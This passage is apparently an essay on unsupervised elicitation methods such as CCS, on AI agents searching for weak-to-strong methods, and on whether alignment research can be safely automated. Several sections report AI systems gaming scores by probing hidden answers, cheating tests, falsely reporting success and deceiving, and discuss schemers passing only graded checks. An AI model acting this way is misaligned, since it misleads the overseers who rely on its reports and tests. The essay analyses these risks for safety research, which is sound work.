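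The CCS formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's activations separate left-wing from right-wing statements sharply, but true from false ones only faintly. A probe could assign a probability of 0.95 to "true" and 0.05 to "false" for every left-wing statement, and the reverse for every right-wing one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the total is just the confidence term, 0.05², or 0.0025. A probe that tracked truth might assign 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a total of 0.09. CCS minimizes this total, so it would select the political probe. The wording of the question can affect the activations, but the formula doesn't reward the probe for answering the question.

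*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already made this objection to CCS and predicted that it would apply to other methods based on consistency. ICM also requires labels to predict one another, but that doesn't remove the problem in principle, because political labels can predict one another too. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats such methods as a search for the set of labels that is jointly most probable under a pretrained model. They succeed when the model's probabilities closely approximate the process that produced the data. On LIAR, the most probable set of labels may sort political statements by party instead of by truth.

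### Rare cases and questions without answers

Safety work often involves looking for a few bad cases among many good ones. Canavan and colleagues studied this situation using sequences of ten computer commands issued by an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do its assigned task. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

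With the 99% and 100% sets, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe. This probe was trained on comparisons of numbers, yet it detected malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The imbalance couldn't affect it because it wasn't trained on those sets. But on the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 CCS reached with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that performance was low even with balanced data, partly because the probes picked up features such as answer length.

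An imbalance between correct and incorrect training solutions can damage CCS before the probe is fitted. CCS first averages the activations of all the "yes" versions and subtracts that average from each one's activations, and does the same for the "no" versions. This stops the probe from just detecting the word. But if every training solution is correct, every "yes" version is true, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false statements. As expected, CCS did much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. By the same reasoning, it should also have failed when all of them were incorrect, but it did as well as with balanced data or better. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it.

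The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as whether the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to value judgements. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues defined a *relative confidence*,

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

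where G stands for the scores on the mathematics solutions, P for the scores on the political claims, and μ for their averages. It approaches 1 when the mathematics scores are spread widely and the political ones cluster in the middle. It is 0.5 when the two sets of scores look the same.

No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6 with the 70-billion-parameter model, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the mathematics scores spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones. The methods therefore gave almost no sign of which questions had answers. CCS learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal claims as correct. A method like this would probably also confidently label the claim that Hodgkin was the most important crystallographer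 of her century as true or false.

### Why several weak methods don't add up to a strong one

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they pooled the votes of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would detect truth, and reversed the vote of any probe that usually disagreed with the group. Second, they combined unlabelled data from the hard task with labelled comparisons of numbers, either by fitting one probe to both or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons.

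Some of these combinations helped on some datasets. On LIAR, pools of probes built from the main patterns of variation in the activations were the only method whose answers tracked accuracy more than politics. They failed on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, because when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for explicit content, or better. With bootstrapped prompting, toxicity did not distort the answers on Civil Comments, but politics did on LIAR. Without labels, a developer couldn't tell which of the two methods to trust on a new dataset.

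Neither remedy removes the cause. If most probes in a pool detect political leaning, a vote will amplify it. Labelled comparisons of numbers teach a probe something about truth, but they can't teach it to ignore political leaning because they have no political content. A probe that responds to both could get every comparison right and still sort political statements by party. An earlier remedy, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately, but it made no appreciable difference to CCS when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

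The study covers only two models, both from 2024, and no methods that retrain the model. It uses bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for ICM. Its mixture of school mathematics and political opinions is artificial. However, the researchers also helped the methods by making two choices that a developer without labels would have to guess. They used correct labels to decide which side of each label-free probe meant "true", and they chose the layer of the model where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K.

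### Failures that nobody sees

Canavan and colleagues could report these failures only because they had the answers. Suppose a developer wants to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. No labelled examples exist, so the developer chooses a method that did well on GSM8K. If the method picks up something else, such as how formal a message sounds, its verdicts will still be consistent and confident, because the method optimizes for those properties. In the LIAR example, the wrong probe had the better total, so a developer with no other measure of quality would choose that probe and might not discover the mistake until it caused serious harm.

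A developer can check for some distractions without labels. Changing which answer the professor supports shouldn't change which solution is correct, so a method whose verdict changes with the professor's opinion is unreliable. But this check works only for distractions that somebody has thought of. The researchers recommend testing new methods on datasets that share the difficulties of the intended use, and warn that success on their own datasets wouldn't rule out other problems.

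### AI agents search for better methods

PGR is a single number that a program can compute, so AI agents can search for methods that raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned this search to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the strong model had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

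Some of that score may come from repeated attempts. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. They also found that they could extract the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated scoring on the same test still favours methods that suit it.

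Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and programming, and allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

| Method | Chat preferences (used in the search) | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | Not stated | About half the agents' best |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
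| Agents' second-best method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method still worked well in mathematics but lost half its benefit in programming. The second-best method relied heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse for code, and the model ended up performing worse than its supervisor.

The benefit disappeared at larger scale. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested had scored 0.78, so the one that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at this scale. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the large model's preferences was too simple. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit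 features of the particular data and models on which they were found.

Ordinary checks can miss this kind of dependence. The mathematics test included competition problems from a different source than the training problems, and the programming test included harder problems from the same source as its training problems. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and another identified which model had written each program and how often that model was correct. Methods based on patterns like these also did well on the less familiar problems, because those problems had the same patterns.

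One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, uses CCS to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust, then rewards the strong model for consistent and confident predictions. It could therefore share the weakness that Canavan and colleagues found in CCS. Adding a professor's opinion to the chat data would be an easy way to check, but Wen and colleagues don't report such a test.

A follow-up from August 2026 had more success with a larger model. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of longer conversations. But the agents were improving scores on safety benchmarks, which already have a way to tell good behaviour from bad. The result therefore doesn't show that a label-free method would also work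 on a larger model or in longer conversations.

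## Can checkable tasks show that AI judgement in alignment research is sound?

The agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods had a program to score every attempt. Anthropic chose the problem for that reason, and notes that most alignment problems are much messier. Someone still has to judge whether a high score means a more powerful system would be safe, and no program can grade that judgement. Under some plans, AI would eventually make that judgement too.

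In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, Leike says he wants AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which could multiply the field's output by as much as a thousand. If all tasks take equal time, people who do only 1% of them can get through 100 times as many projects. But they then have 100 times as much research to judge, unless AI does the judging too.

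Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe how such a programme might work. Human researchers and an AI system that the developer trusts study that system's successor. They produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next system. A mistake at one stage can therefore lead to an unsafe system helping to assess the next one.

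Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that research agents aren't scheming, but still expect them to make mistakes that are hard to catch. Training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents also make mistakes that a person is unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test work out what the test is for. Other failures are easier to catch. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

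### A proxy that nobody can check

A *training proxy* is a task that is easier to train on than the *true task*, the one an agent is meant to do. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. A developer can grade the predictions against the recorded outcomes. Training on the proxy might well help with the true task, since an agent that predicts accurately may have learned what drives a model's behaviour.

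Suppose, though, that the existing evaluations all pressure a model to contradict a well-known fact, and that models behave well whenever they recognise this set-up. An agent could predict the outcomes with 95% accuracy just by learning which set-ups models recognise. When the agent designs its own experiment, it may produce another of the same kind, which a dishonest model would pass. A second agent with the same accuracy might understand honesty much better. To tell the two agents apart, somebody has to grade the experiments they design, but the developer used a proxy because nobody could grade them reliably.

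Bowkis and colleagues are also sceptical of Amodei's hope that training on more and more checkable tasks will produce good judgement on other tasks. Models have become good at writing, but this may be because people can judge writing reliably and developers train on those judgements directly. The experiments on mathematics and conversation fit this explanation, since chat training improved conversation far more than maths training did.

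Scoring methods on several proxies at once seems to help them generalize. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the August 2026 study in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. An agent's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. For all ten kinds, the top-scoring method also did better than no training on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize.

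Anthropic then tried something close to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It had Claude Sonnet 5 devise alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider such work comparatively safe to automate because it relies on an objective benchmark, not a fallible person, to determine what works. But people still chose the benchmarks. Anthropic accepts that its audits are "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and it didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

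### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also go wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system isn't scheming. Each study would always reach this conclusion if the system isn't scheming, and would have a 20% chance of reaching it if the system is. Before the studies, the developer thought there was a 50% chance that the system was scheming. How much the ten results should reassure the developer depends on whether the studies would be wrong in the same cases.

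| How the studies' errors are related | Chance that all ten clear a scheming system | Probability of scheming after ten good results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| All fail together 5% of the time, with other errors independent | 5% | 5% |
| All depend entirely on one assumption | 20% | 17% |

In the last row, nine of the ten studies add no evidence, because one study alone would also leave a 17% probability of scheming. In the middle row, the shared assumption accounts for only a quarter of each study's 20% error rate, but it still makes all ten studies almost 500,000 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their errors were independent.

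In Bowkis and colleagues' example, all ten papers rely on the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned from text. Studies can also share a method, agents can share weights and training data, and reviewers can share a bias. Comparing studies two at a time won't find every connection. If two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are unrelated, but any two together determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out fail at once.

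An assessment that relies on a few key studies is easier to put together, but the developer then has to trust whoever picked them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. The agent would be scored on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. People would have much less to read, but the first agent would earn as much credit for preserving a wrong conclusion as for preserving a right one.

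### Tests that are unsafe to run

Most sciences survive errors of judgement because later experiments expose those errors. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why alignment research may lack this safeguard. The most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but some may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but may not show what it does in a human body.

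A developer building an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. The system could start with a virtual trading wallet, move to a real one, and finally try to raise the value of a company. Each step carries more financial and legal risk, but the developer can usually recover from a loss and try again. Research on making AI more capable also involves fuzzy questions, such as whether an idea is worth pursuing, but good ideas eventually raise benchmark scores. But the direct test of whether a superintelligent system is safe would be to deploy it, and if it is unsafe, the developer may not get a second attempt.

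A commenter on the note takes some comfort from AI progress having so far been rapid but continuous. If that lasts, developers can learn from the failures of systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Leike, now at Anthropic, gives an example. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, and Anthropic mostly corrected this before release. Claude Opus 4.5, released six months after Opus 4, did much better in automated audits. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Developers can also learn little from weaker systems about one that would behave well only until it was powerful enough to get away with behaving badly.

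### Leike's case that people can judge the research

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level one, and level-three tasks with help from an assistant trained on level two. For example, a reviewer may be unable to find every bug in a large program but can confirm a bug once an assistant points to the faulty line. Alignment research at level two would have no flaws that people could confirm once pointed out, and Leike thinks research of that standard would help a lot.

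Leike accepts that a system trained to please its reviewers may learn to fool them, and that it is hard to know which level a proposal belongs to. But he argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, researchers would struggle to convince one another, and each would have to arrive at every good idea alone. This is a good reason to think researchers can recognise some good ideas, but it doesn't show how often they accept bad ones, as physicists did with the aether.

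By 2026 Leike conceded that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Leike still expects automated alignment research to work, partly because researchers can already measure progress in several areas with PGR or automated audits. One commenter objects that PGR is easy to compute but doesn't capture the hard part of the problem.

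Leike also thinks that people can leave aligning a superintelligence to an AI researcher, provided they build one that is as good as they are and trustworthy enough to take over. He thinks they will be able to read its work. If it lacks *research taste*, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, it can try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. But repeating an experiment won't expose a mistaken assumption that all the agents share. Leike adds that decisions about taste take researchers very little time. These decisions may still matter more than that suggests, because a researcher can decide in a minute that an honesty test is valid, and every later result that uses the test depends on that decision.

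Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, disagreed with Leike in the comments. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas a single model, or a few closely related ones, could make the same mistake across the whole field. Judgement also enters every step of research, down to which results to plot, so nobody can check it separately.

Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep reviewing the important results for a time and to adjust their instructions when they find such errors. He thinks most of the small judgement calls don't matter much. He added that developers can collect training data from alignment researchers for human-level work. Pfau answered that a model that has seen far more research than any person may develop research taste that people can't follow. People would then have to let the model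 choose the direction of research or give up much of the speed they wanted from it.

Human review can correct errors that people eventually notice, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that reviewers miss. Neither side has an estimate of how common those would be.

### When could a developer rely on generalization?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, but attaches conditions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this is good evidence only if Bob couldn't have invented such a story, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little.

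One way to judge the process is to study how training carries over. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a system on difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on difficulty 3. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work on a scheming system, which could do well on every problem it expects people to grade and badly on the rest. The prediction also assumes that the step from difficulty 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. This is plausible if the hardest problems just take longer to check, but less so if people can't grade them because of a shared bias.

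Carlsmith is most optimistic about empirical alignment research, where experiments can expose a bad idea, and less optimistic about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. He proposes automating empirical research first, then using large amounts of it to test ways of judging conceptual research. But he accepts that the safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. A mistaken assumption shared across that evidence could undermine the estimate even if every experiment was well done.

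The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, whose 2025 plan Bowkis and colleagues also draw on, compares handing research over to AI with leaving people in charge. Clymer thinks the handover improves safety if the agents are more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and are about as safe as they appear to be. To show the second, a developer would need to establish three things:

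1. The agents behave more safely than people in tests.
2. The tests resemble the work that the agents will take over.
3. The agents aren't faking good behaviour.

The second condition is difficult to meet for research that nobody can grade. Clymer also notes that a realistic test could require the equivalent of years of human work. He proposes instead that the agents make their tests gradually harder as they take on harder work, so that no single step is large. He compares this to nudging a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after each small push. He doesn't know whether AI systems would behave like this. At each step, the agents have to notice and repair whatever went wrong at the previous one, so an error that none of them can detect would carry over to the next step. Clymer therefore wants agents that are no more likely to go wrong together than people and agents are.

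### Predict the result, or judge it better

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether a proxy works. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict performance on the true task without grading it, or they could get better at grading the true task and test the proxy directly.

Researchers are a long way from having such a theory, as the mixed results on truth-seeking and CCS show. A model's activations before narrow training help predict where bad behaviour will spread, but researchers confirmed this by testing the model afterwards. They would also have to test a theory for ungradable research on gradable tasks before trusting it, which raises the same question as the proxy about whether the results carry over. People could at least examine the theory's reasoning.

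Better grading would probably rely on scalable oversight. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one might defend a study while the other looks for its weakest step, so that a person has to judge only that step. That judgement may still be difficult. For example, researchers often experiment on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and a judge would have to decide how much such an experiment reveals about a new system. Dividing up the work helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

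Combining the answers is also difficult. The original form of debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, so one faulty step is enough to defeat it. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and people can judge all ten studies in the earlier example correctly but still multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent. A *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of how each uncertain claim depends on others, partly solves this problem, but the people who build it can include only the connections they know about.

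The two approaches can also support each other. As with factuality, a developer could train on a proxy that needs few resources and use a more resource-intensive oversight method to check a sample of results. Prasad and colleagues could look up the facts, but in alignment research the developer would first have to show that the oversight method works.

### Substitutes for research that nobody can grade

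To test either approach, researchers need tasks that resemble ungradable research but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, as in sandwiching. In Carlsmith's version, physicists who don't know string theory would use an AI system to reproduce recent results in that field. Experts would then check whether the oversight method had led the physicists to the right answers.

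They also suggest using research that people finished after a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. An experiment on training proxies could go as follows.

1. Researchers choose an older model, because people have settled more questions since its cutoff.
2. They train several copies, each on a different proxy, such as predicting experimental outcomes.
3. They give each copy the notes and code from the early stages of a finished project and ask it to continue.
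4. They compare its decisions with what the project eventually found, and see which proxy led to the best judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose asking agents to forecast groups of related events, which would directly test whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent. In another proposed experiment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them.

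Leike described a similar method in 2023. Researchers take a real answer, insert a subtle flaw, and show a reviewer either the original or the altered version. They then measure whether an AI assistant helps the reviewer find the flaw. In an earlier experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model. An audience member pointed out that an assistant might just recognise that the text had been altered. Leike agreed that it could be difficult to remove clues that the text was altered.

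These substitutes are more informative than a proxy that nobody compares with real research, but they leave out some of the hardest cases. Experts grade the first kind of task, so a bias that all experts share would go unnoticed. Finished projects exclude work that people couldn't complete, and their answers may be easier to recognise than answers to open questions. Carlsmith notes that good test cases are particularly scarce in philosophy and forecasting, the fields closest to conceptual alignment research, though he thinks philosophers agree fairly well on whether a particular argument or objection is good.

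The number of cases also limits what the tests can show. If an agent made no serious misjudgement in 30 finished projects, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 projects without a failure, and the result would apply only to projects like those in the test.
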